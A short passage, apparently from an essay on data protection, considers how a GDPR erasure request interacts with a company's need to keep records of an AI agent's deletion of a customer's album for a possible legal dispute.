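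A request for erasure raises the same problem for a single customer. If the customer with the missing album closes her account and asks the company to erase her data, the GDPR lets the company keep what it needs to establish or defend a legal claim. That exception could cover the records of the album's deletion, but is unlikely to cover her entire history with the agent. The company has to decide which parts of the transcript are relevant before it knows which facts will decide the dispute.
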